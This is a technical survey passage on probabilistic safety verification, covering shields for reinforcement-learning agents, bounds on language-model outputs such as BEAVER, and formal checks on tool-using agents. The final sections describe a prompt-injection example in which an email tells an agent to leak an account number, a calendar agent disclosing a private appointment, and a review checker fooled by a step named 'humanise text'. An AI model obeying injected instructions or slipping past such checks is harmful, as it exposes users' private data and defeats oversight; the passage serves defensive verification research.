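For some models, this method finds a small core orders of magnitude faster than a verifier can build the full set of states. But if every state can be reached from every other, the only core may be the whole system, because a long enough run will visit every state. For such systems, Křetínský and Meggendorfer use an n-step core, a set of states that the system leaves within n steps with probability less than ε.

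Partial exploration can use a stochastic policy's small probabilities only if the model includes them. In the induced MDP of the ledge, which omits them, the worst choice is to step off at once, so any core with ε below 1 has to include the fall. In the induced Markov chain, the robot leaves the ledge within 100 steps with probability 0.095, so the ledge alone is a 100-step core for ε = 0.1.

A verifier can sometimes stop even earlier if it is used to answer only one question. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example in which one action reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The other action leads to a dead end with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an unexplored region, so it can reach the target with probability at most 0.7. The maximum probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.8, whatever the unexplored region contains.

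### Noise without limits

Gaussian noise can have any size, so the exact set of possible states may be the whole space. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, note that a requirement to stay in any bounded region would then almost always fail. They instead seek a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure.

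Chen (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Stochastic Systems*, defines a δ-probabilistic reachable set at time t as a set R that satisfies

P(Xₜ ∈ R) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Xₜ is the state at time t. The inequality must hold for every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of bounded disturbances. One way to build such a set is to compute the reachable set without the random noise, using any of the usual tools, and then enlarge it by a margin r. The margin must be large enough that noise pushes the system further than r from its noise-free path with probability at most δ.

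Set erosion applies the margin to the safe region instead. The verifier shrinks the region by r on all sides and checks that the noise-free system stays inside the smaller region. If it does, and the real system stays within r of its noise-free path at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, then the real system stays in the original region with at least that probability.

For a system with one state variable, Liu and colleagues' margin at step t simplifies to

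r = σ · √(2 · S · ln(2T/δ)), with S = 1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.

Here σ measures the size of the noise at each step, T is the horizon, and L limits how much the distance between two paths can grow in one step.

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor with walls 100 centimetres from the centre line. Each second, the air shifts the drone sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the drone does not correct for this, so L = 1 and S = t. For T = 100 and δ = 0.001, the margin at the last step is √(2 · 100 · ln 200,000), or about 49 centimetres. The verifier must therefore prove that the drone would stay within 51 centimetres of the centre line without noise.

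This margin covers all 100 steps together, whereas a probabilistic reachable set covers only one moment. A drone that is inside the corridor with probability 0.999 at each moment may still have a probability much higher than 0.001 of hitting a wall at some point. Liu and colleagues account for this with a union bound over the steps, which widens the margin only slightly, from the 39 centimetres needed for the last step alone.

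A worst-case analysis would first find a limit that the noise stays below at every step with probability 0.999, which is about 4.9 centimetres. It would then assume that the drone drifts that far in the same direction every second. The resulting margin would be 4.9 metres, ten times as large, because the analysis does not account for random shifts mostly cancelling out.

Reducing the risk level δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ widens the margin only from 49 to 72 centimetres. Chen compares this with a simpler method, based on a general inequality about averages, in which the margin grows with √(1/δ) instead of √ln(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, √(1/δ) is 100,000 and √ln(1/δ) is 4.8.

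The margin depends strongly on L. If the drone corrects a tenth of its sideways error every second, L is 0.9 and the margin never exceeds about 11 centimetres. If errors grow by a tenth every second, L is 1.1 and the margin after 100 seconds is about 1.5 kilometres, too wide for any corridor.

Liu and colleagues assume that very large disturbances are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Any noise with a fixed maximum and an average of zero satisfies this assumption. But if very large disturbances, such as strong gusts, are more common than that, the margin may be too small.

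### Forbidding the action

Engineers can also change the policy so that it never takes the dangerous action. A mask sets the probability of selected actions to 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the robot's program masks OFF, its failure probability on the ledge is 0, and the verifier can leave OFF out. The verified model then matches the deployed program, which it would not if only the verifier dropped the action.

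A mask should remove actions because they are dangerous, not just because they are unlikely. Suppose a robot circling in a loop leaves for its charger with probability 0.001 at each step. It eventually gets there with probability 1. If a mask removes every action with probability below 0.01, the robot circles until its battery is empty.

A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to decide during a run which actions to allow. When the policy chooses a forbidden action, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. A classical shield forbids any action that could lead to an unsafe state, however small the probability. It makes every policy safe and does not change the actions of a policy that was already safe.

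Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee both properties in every MDP when the failure probability must be at most p, for 0 < p < 1. In an example like the one in their proof, a robot arrives at a north door or a south door, with probability 0.5 each. At either door it can wait, which is safe, or jump, which is fatal. The failure probability must be at most 0.5.

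A policy that jumps at only one door, north or south, meets the requirement, but a policy that jumps at both fails with probability 1. When the robot is about to jump at the north door, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done at the south door. If the shield allows the jump at both doors, it allows the unsafe policy, but if it forbids the jump at either door, it interferes with a safe one.

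### Shields that allow some risk

An earlier design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable failure probability by more than a chosen factor, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the overall failure probability. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, an agent passes three points. At the first two, it can continue safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it always fails with probability 0.1. The limit on the overall failure probability is 0.2. With one risky action, the overall probability is 0.19, but with two it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Each risky action less than doubles the lowest achievable failure probability, so a δ-shield with a factor of two allows both.

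Whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already taken the first, so the shield needs to remember the run so far. Heck and colleagues describe several shields that do this:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would act as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but at the two doors it allows both jumps.
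- A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would act as dangerously as possible on those paths. It guarantees safety, but at the two doors it forbids both jumps. In the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.
- A saturated shield guarantees safety and can't allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. At the two doors, it could allow the jump at the north door and always forbid it at the south door.

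One way to build a shield that approaches saturation is to start with a classical shield and add permitted choices one at a time, for example from a log of earlier runs. Each addition is kept only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow has a failure probability within the limit. The shield can also grow once the agent is in use, but only between runs. Changing it during a run can allow an unsafe policy, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself.

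The table gives results for agents trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the failure probability. The new shield is the one built from a log.

| Task | Failure probability without a shield | Choices allowed by classical shield | Choices allowed by new shield | Failure probability with new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 97% | 0.125 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77% | 91% | 0.097 |
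| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 21% | 66% | 0.200 |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.912 | 16% | 74% | 0.200 |

In the corridor, the classical shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices even though the agent already met the requirement. In power management, a variant of the δ-shield allowed every choice and left the failure probability at 0.479, even when the limit was 0.01. The new shields are not always the least restrictive. For a cautious drone with a failure probability of only 0.014, the δ-shield correctly allowed every choice, while the new shield blocked about 15%.

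### Shields without an exact model

Heck and colleagues assume that the shield has the exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops this assumption and requires safety under the worst probabilities in a given set, as in an interval MDP. Its shield allows exactly the policies that meet this requirement. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' impossibility result only if the two works differ in what a shield can observe or require of the policy. A shield that had information about the policy's choices on other paths would not face the problem of the two doors.

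*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an interval MDP from recorded runs. If this model contains the true MDP, which it does with a stated confidence, every action the shield allows also meets the safety threshold in the real environment. With few runs, the intervals are wide and the shield has to forbid more actions.

More data can relax these restrictions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield from the new estimates. The agent then has to explore enough to improve the model without taking too much risk.

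Some shields avoid needing a complete model by looking only one or a few steps ahead, so they can miss dangers that develop slowly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second component to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre, rather than a single step, will end safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer without reducing task performance. But the estimate is learned, so it isn't a proven bound.

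El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) warn in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* that a shield that intervenes too much can prevent agents from finding the best policy. In their method, an agent that tries a forbidden action stays where it is and loses a point, so it learns to avoid such actions. They conclude that the shield is unnecessary after training. However, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained network will never choose a forbidden action, so engineers should verify the network or leave the shield on.

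### Making sure the most probable action is safe

If a program always takes the most probable action, the unsafe actions can have substantial probabilities without causing harm. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use this to retrain policies safely. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. If a state has n safe actions, the most probable action is certainly safe when the safe actions have a total probability above

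n / (1 + n).

Under this condition, the unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + n), so the average probability of the n safe actions is above 1/(1 + n). At least one safe action is therefore more probable than any unsafe action, so no unsafe action can be the most probable.

The threshold rises with the number of safe actions, because the safe probability may be spread over many actions while the unsafe probability is all on one. It is 0.5 for one safe action, 0.75 for three, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99.

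The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy that gives its one safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 does not meet it, although the most probable action is safe. Below the threshold, raising the total probability of the safe actions can even make the most probable action unsafe. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the most probable action is safe. If the safe actions change to 0.38 and 0.23, their total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action, now at 0.39, becomes the most probable.

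The guarantee does not cover a policy that samples its actions. With three safe actions, the unsafe ones can have a total probability of almost 0.25. Over ten such states, the probability that a sampling agent takes at least one unsafe action could reach about 0.94. Anisimov and colleagues explicitly assume that the deployed agent always takes its most probable action. Without this assumption, the probability of an unsafe action at each step would have to be small enough for the sum over all steps to be acceptable.

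One method for keeping a policy safe during retraining looks for a range around each of the network's weights such that the safety condition holds for every combination of weights within these ranges. The proof uses interval bound propagation, applied to weights instead of inputs. Training for a new task then proceeds as usual, except that after each update the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. Every version of the policy therefore stays safe in the original task.

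The test used Frozen Lake, with the holes in different places in the new task. After ordinary retraining, the most probable action was safe in 88% of the states of the original lake where a mistake was possible, but only 10% of runs were safe. A method that penalises changes to important weights raised these figures to 94% and 60%. With the restricted weights, both were 100%.

The restriction did little harm to performance in these tests. On a four-by-four lake, all three methods always reached the goal in the new task. In the original task, the restricted policy's average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.90, while the ordinary method's fell to 0. On an eight-by-eight lake, the restricted policy did somewhat worse than the others in the new task.

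In a second game, where an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the restricted policy earned as much in the new task as the ordinarily retrained policy. But its reward in the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary retraining. The restriction preserves safety but not performance, and the permitted ranges may not contain any policy that performs well in either task. The method also requires a complete list of the states in which an unsafe action is possible, which is easy to compile for a small grid but not for a car.

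## Language models as policies

A language model is a stochastic policy that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and each action adds one token. Plain softmax sampling gives every token a nonzero probability in every state, so the model can write any string that fits within its length limit.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If a forbidden string has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻⁶, the model writes the string with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Because this is not zero, the requirement that the model never outputs the string fails, as it would for any other string that tokens can spell. The alarm is correct, since every path through the support has positive probability, but it would be equally correct for any other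 model with the same vocabulary.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that safety training can make harmful output extremely improbable but rarely reduces its probability to zero. Computing that probability exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible responses of 32 tokens.

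### Decoding rules that remove tokens

Programs that run language models often choose from a shortened list of tokens. Suppose the five possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so k = 2 gives 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. For p = 0.9, it keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a given rule, such as the grammar of a programming language.

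| Decoding rule | Tokens that remain possible | What a proof of "never" depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | all | no such proof is possible in exact arithmetic |
| Top-k | the k most probable | the prompt, k and the order of the tokens near the cut-off |
| Top-p | the most probable, up to a total of p | the prompt, p and the exact probabilities |
| Greedy | one | the prompt and how the program breaks near-ties |
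| Constrained | those the rule permits | the rule, and the filter staying in place |

Top-k and top-p sampling remove improbable tokens, whether or not they are unsafe. With p = 0.9, a token with a probability above 0.1 is always kept, because the others total less than 0.9. Top-k with k = 50 still allows more than 10⁵⁴ responses of 32 tokens, and a token removed in one context may be kept in another. To prove that a model never produces an unsafe response under either rule, a verifier has to search the remaining responses separately for each prompt. Greedy decoding leaves one response per prompt, so a single run shows whether the model responds safely to that prompt.

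A proof based on constrained decoding holds for every prompt and every set of weights, because the filter applies whatever probabilities the model assigns. But it can guarantee only what the filter's rule can express. A rule can ensure that a response names one of three permitted tools, but a rule that allows only harmless advice is much harder to write. The filter also has to check the text as a whole, because a model can usually spell a banned word with shorter tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has the weights can remove such filters.

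A verifier can also shorten the list of candidate tokens just for the analysis. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) restricts each step to the k most probable tokens, shortens the list further with a threshold on cumulative probability, and model-checks the text generation that remains. The results apply to a model that samples this way. If the deployed model samples from the full distribution, the verifier has to add back the omitted probability. Dropping 1% of the probability at each step omits up to 27.5% over 32 tokens.

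Removing unsafe actions one step at a time may leave a policy with no safe way to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, study this problem in vision-language-action policies, which control robots based on camera images and written instructions. In the simplest version of their theory, each candidate action has a score equal to the probability that the unchanged policy will complete the task safely after taking it. They distinguish whether this score is above zero, which they call support, from how large it is. An action with a score of zero is a dead end for this policy, although another controller might still succeed after it. Analysing support alone can find dead ends, but it does not distinguish a score of 0.001 from one of 0.9. Their decoder only estimates the scores, so it doesn't prove anything about a particular run. In six test settings,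 it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

### How BEAVER bounds the probability of a safe response

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues first posted in December 2025, uses the model's probabilities to bound the chance that its response to a given prompt is safe. It requires an oracle, a program that labels a complete response safe or unsafe, and the probability of every possible next token. The oracle can be a search for forbidden words or a trained classifier, as long as it always gives the same text the same label.

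The verifier arranges possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The leaves of the part explored so far make up the frontier. Each leaf is a complete response that the oracle has labelled safe or unsafe, or it is still open. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty response, which is open and has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable open leaf.
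3. If it is a complete response, have the oracle label it. If not, run the model once to get the probability of every next token, and replace the leaf with its one-token extensions.
4. Stop when every open leaf has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses, or when the computing budget runs out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose complete responses with a total probability of 0.6 are confirmed safe, others with a total of 0.1 are confirmed unsafe, and the remaining 0.3 is open. The probability of a safe response then has a lower bound of 0.6, reached if all the open responses are unsafe, and an upper bound of 0.9, reached if they are all safe.

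These bounds hold at every step, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid result. The probabilities of the leaves always add up to 1. Extending a leaf divides its probability among its extensions, which leaves both bounds unchanged. Labelling a response raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. Like any over-approximation, the open part of the tree allows every continuation, but its total probability is known, so the bounds can be much tighter than the range of 0 to 1 that the support alone would give.

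Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a model that suggests commands for listing files. A response is unsafe if it contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of a password file. In the first run, the model assigns 60% probability to "ls", 15% to "echo", 12% to "rm", 5% each to "chmod" and "cat", and 3% to an empty response. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs. By then it has confirmed three safe responses, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one unsafe response, a command to delete the home directory, with probability 0.09. The probability of a safe response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

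In this example, nothing that follows "rm" or "chmod" can make the response safe again. The verifier can therefore label both branches unsafe as soon as they appear, which saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

Always expanding the most probable leaf takes the fewest expansions to reach a given tolerance ε. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, so if an unfinished sequence has a probability above ε, all its prefixes do too. Any verifier has to expand every unfinished sequence above ε, and BEAVER expands no others. However, the tolerance limits the probability of each open leaf, not their total, so with a tolerance of 0.001, 300 open leaves can still leave the bounds 0.3 apart.

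To save memory, the program discards very unlikely tokens and open sequences but still counts their probability as open. In the experiments, the discarded probability averaged 0.024 for computer code and 0.018 for toxic text, so it added little to the gap between the bounds.

### Results on five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

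- **Privacy:** the model receives a person's name and has to supply an email address. The response is unsafe if it contains an address from a set leaked in the Enron emails.
- **Code:** the model continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The response is unsafe if it matches a known pattern of insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** the model continues a sentence. The response is unsafe if a classifier gives any part of it, counted from the beginning, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

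Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke unsafe output. A prompt counted as risky if both bounds on the probability of a safe response were below 0.9, as safe if both were at least 0.9, and as undecided otherwise. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
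| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all five models, 6% of the privacy verdicts, 46% of the code verdicts and 21% of the toxicity verdicts were undecided. Verifying one code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

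The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete responses at random. This verifier is also sound, because it adds up the known probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn instead of estimating a rate from their frequency. But it has to run the model for every token of every response, and a repeated response gives it no new information. With the same maximum budget, it left 59% of the code verdicts and 78% of the toxicity verdicts undecided. BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for code, and on average it ran the model less often. For privacy, the two reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many model runs.

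Nazeri and colleagues' method searches the same tree but bounds the probability of harm only from below. It steers the search towards harmful responses, using directions in the model's internal activity that are associated with harmful text, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a valid lower bound even if the steering works badly, because a poor search only misses harmful responses. This is an under-approximation, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. It is most useful when harm is so rare that ordinary sampling finds none and can give only a lower bound of zero. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget as BEAVER. It identified between 6 and 20 risky prompts, depending on the task and model, while BEAVER identified between 8 and 47.

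A bound for one prompt does not apply to another, even if only a word has changed. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew their 300 prompts at random from larger collections and used the number of risky ones to calculate a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for every one of the five models. These prompts were designed to cause failures, so the figure does not measure how often the models leak addresses in ordinary use.

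### Undecided prompts and longer responses

A lower tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires many more model runs. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per task, including the average number of times the verifier ran the model for each prompt.

| Tolerance | Code: undecided | Code: cost | Toxicity: undecided | Toxicity: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 219 | 118 | 82 |
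| 0.001 | 143 | 1,161 | 103 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 6,126 | 95 | 4,068 |

Variety in wording makes some well-behaved models hard to certify. A model can word a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so the verifier may leave most of them unresolved even if every one is harmless.

Longer responses make the problem worse. The experiments cut responses off after 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Suppose a model is so predictable that its most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step. Its most likely response then has a probability of 0.725 after 32 tokens, 0.0066 after 500 and 0.00004 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the verifier would not label any 1,000-token response, and the bounds could stay at 0 and 1 unless the oracle detected unsafe text earlier in the response.

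The cut-off also means that a "safe" verdict covers only the first 32 tokens of a response, and the model might write something toxic after that. A "risky" verdict still applies to longer responses, because under the toxicity oracle a response that is unsafe within 32 tokens stays unsafe however it continues.

Models that reason before answering produce far more text than this. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning per prompt and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. Each bound is guaranteed for its chain, but conclusions beyond the sampled chains are statistical. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

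Decoding rules that limit which tokens the model can sample make verification easier. With a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and almost all of the newly decided prompts were safe. Greedy decoding left no prompts undecided and needed about 27 model runs per prompt instead of 1,134. These verdicts apply only if the deployed program uses the same decoding settings.

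### Following one action per state

A language model controls a system through the actions its text selects. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to verify language models used as policies. For each state of an MDP, the program writes a prompt that describes the state, and the language model replies. A parser then extracts an action from the reply, and can use a default action if it finds no valid one. A fixed random seed makes the model give the same reply to the same prompt, so the policy is deterministic. The program follows one action per state, builds the resulting Markov chain and checks it with Storm.

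They tested five small open-weight models. In Frozen Lake, four of them fell into the water with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it reached only four states. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so the model never completed the task. In a simplified stock market, one model went bankrupt with probability 0.15, three never did, and another took so long to reason that the program reached its five-hour limit.

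These probabilities are exact for the given seed, prompt wording and parser. Suppose that in some state a model answers LEFT with probability 0.6 and RIGHT with probability 0.4. With a fixed seed, the verifier gets only one of these answers, and which one depends on the seed. If the deployed program draws new random numbers for every reply, it can give either answer, so the computed failure probability may be too low or too high. Gross and colleagues used fixed seeds because Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide next-token probabilities. They also assume that the policy has no memory, so the method does not cover an agent whose prompt includes its earlier conversation.

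Bounds like BEAVER's could fill part of this gap. If the verifier confirms that the reply selects LEFT with probability at least 0.97 and RIGHT with probability at least 0.001, the probability of RIGHT lies between 0.001 and 0.03. Such intervals for every state would give an interval MDP, which Storm can solve, but computing them would require a separate search through possible replies for each state.

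Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output on a deployed system. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their baseline experiment, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities for the same text. Rounding on parallel hardware is one possible cause. If rounding swaps the order of two almost equally probable tokens, all the text that follows may differ, even with greedy decoding. BEAVER's bounds are therefore guaranteed for the probabilities the server returned during verification, which may differ from those it returns in use. A verifier could allow for this by giving each token's probability a small margin, but it would need a proven limit on the variation.

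### Agents that may make any permitted call

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as software that reads files or sends email. Several works from 2026 assume that the model may make any call its permissions allow, in any order, and verify the program around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes this as treating the model as a nondeterministic oracle. In an MDP, this assumption leaves every choice of action open.

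Suppose an agent can read private files, search the web and send email, and the program blocks email once the agent has read a private file. The verifier needs only two abstract states, "has read a private file" and "has not". The program blocks email in the first state, and the agent has nothing private to send in the second. So no sequence of calls can send the contents of a private file by email, however long the run and whatever the model writes. However, the program also blocks harmless emails after the agent reads its first private file.

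Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analyse a calendar agent that reschedules meetings and notifies the people involved. In their example, the agent tells a colleague about the user's private medical appointment, although nobody has attacked it. They model the tools in Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a given length. When the agent has no restrictions, Alloy quickly finds sequences that leak private data. When rules require the user's confirmation or remove private details, Alloy finds no leaks, and the agent can still reschedule an event and email the participants. The result depends on private data being labelled correctly and covers only sequences within the length limit.

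Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the same idea to "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Metere treats the model as an adversary that can request anything, but every request must pass a checkpoint that allows only declared permissions. A separate analysis over-approximates what the scripts can do. With ten permissions, one symbol for everything else and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences to check. The aim is to prove that the skill stays within its declared permissions, but this does not show that those permissions are harmless.

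Some agents follow a workflow graph, which fixes the possible steps in advance and leaves the model to choose between branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) treats every branch as possible. To check that a person always reviews an action before the agent takes it, the tool deletes the review steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach the action. It checks the structure of a 5,000-step graph in about a tenth of a second. Some branches may never occur together in practice, and the researchers have not measured how many false alarms this causes. The tool could also miss errors. For one framework, it recognises human review by the word "human" in a step's name, so a step called "humanise text" could pass as a review.

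Because these proofs allow for every choice the model might make, they remain valid if the model is retrained, replaced or tricked by an attacker. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that an agent system preserves its declared rules whatever the agents propose, although a human supervisor can still override them. *PerMIT* (2026), which concerns agents with long-term memory, assumes a model that sees more data than the real one would. Its theorems cover every strategy of the better-informed model and therefore of the real one.

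The same generality limits the conclusions. As with the robot on the ledge, the maximum failure probability is 1 if any permitted sequence of calls is certain to cause harm. An agent permitted to email customers can also send them false information without breaking a rule about permissions.

Checking one call at a time can also miss a leak. Suppose an agent may offer customers a discount of either 5% or 10%, but must not base its choice on their medical records. Each offer is permitted by itself, and the violation shows only when two customers who are identical except for their records receive different offers. A monitor that sees only one run cannot detect this difference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to explain why approving every action separately does not secure an agent's overall behaviour.

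Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a relative security guarantee for agents facing prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. In one example, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email containing an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The proof compares this agent's runs with those of a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal.

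Under the main theorem, an agent is relatively secure if the program permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. If the program withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read both the untrusted message and a secret, the model can email the secret before the tool is withdrawn. The machine-checked proof covers a large class of model behaviour but not all of it. It assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the model does not use the secret to decide when to obey. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

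An agent that can do nothing is also relatively secure, so developers must test separately whether it can still do its job. The theorem requires a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the model chooses every call as it goes, there is no reference agent to compare it with. A verifier can still prove that such an agent never makes a forbidden sequence of calls, but this theorem does not show what an injected instruction could make it reveal through permitted sequences.
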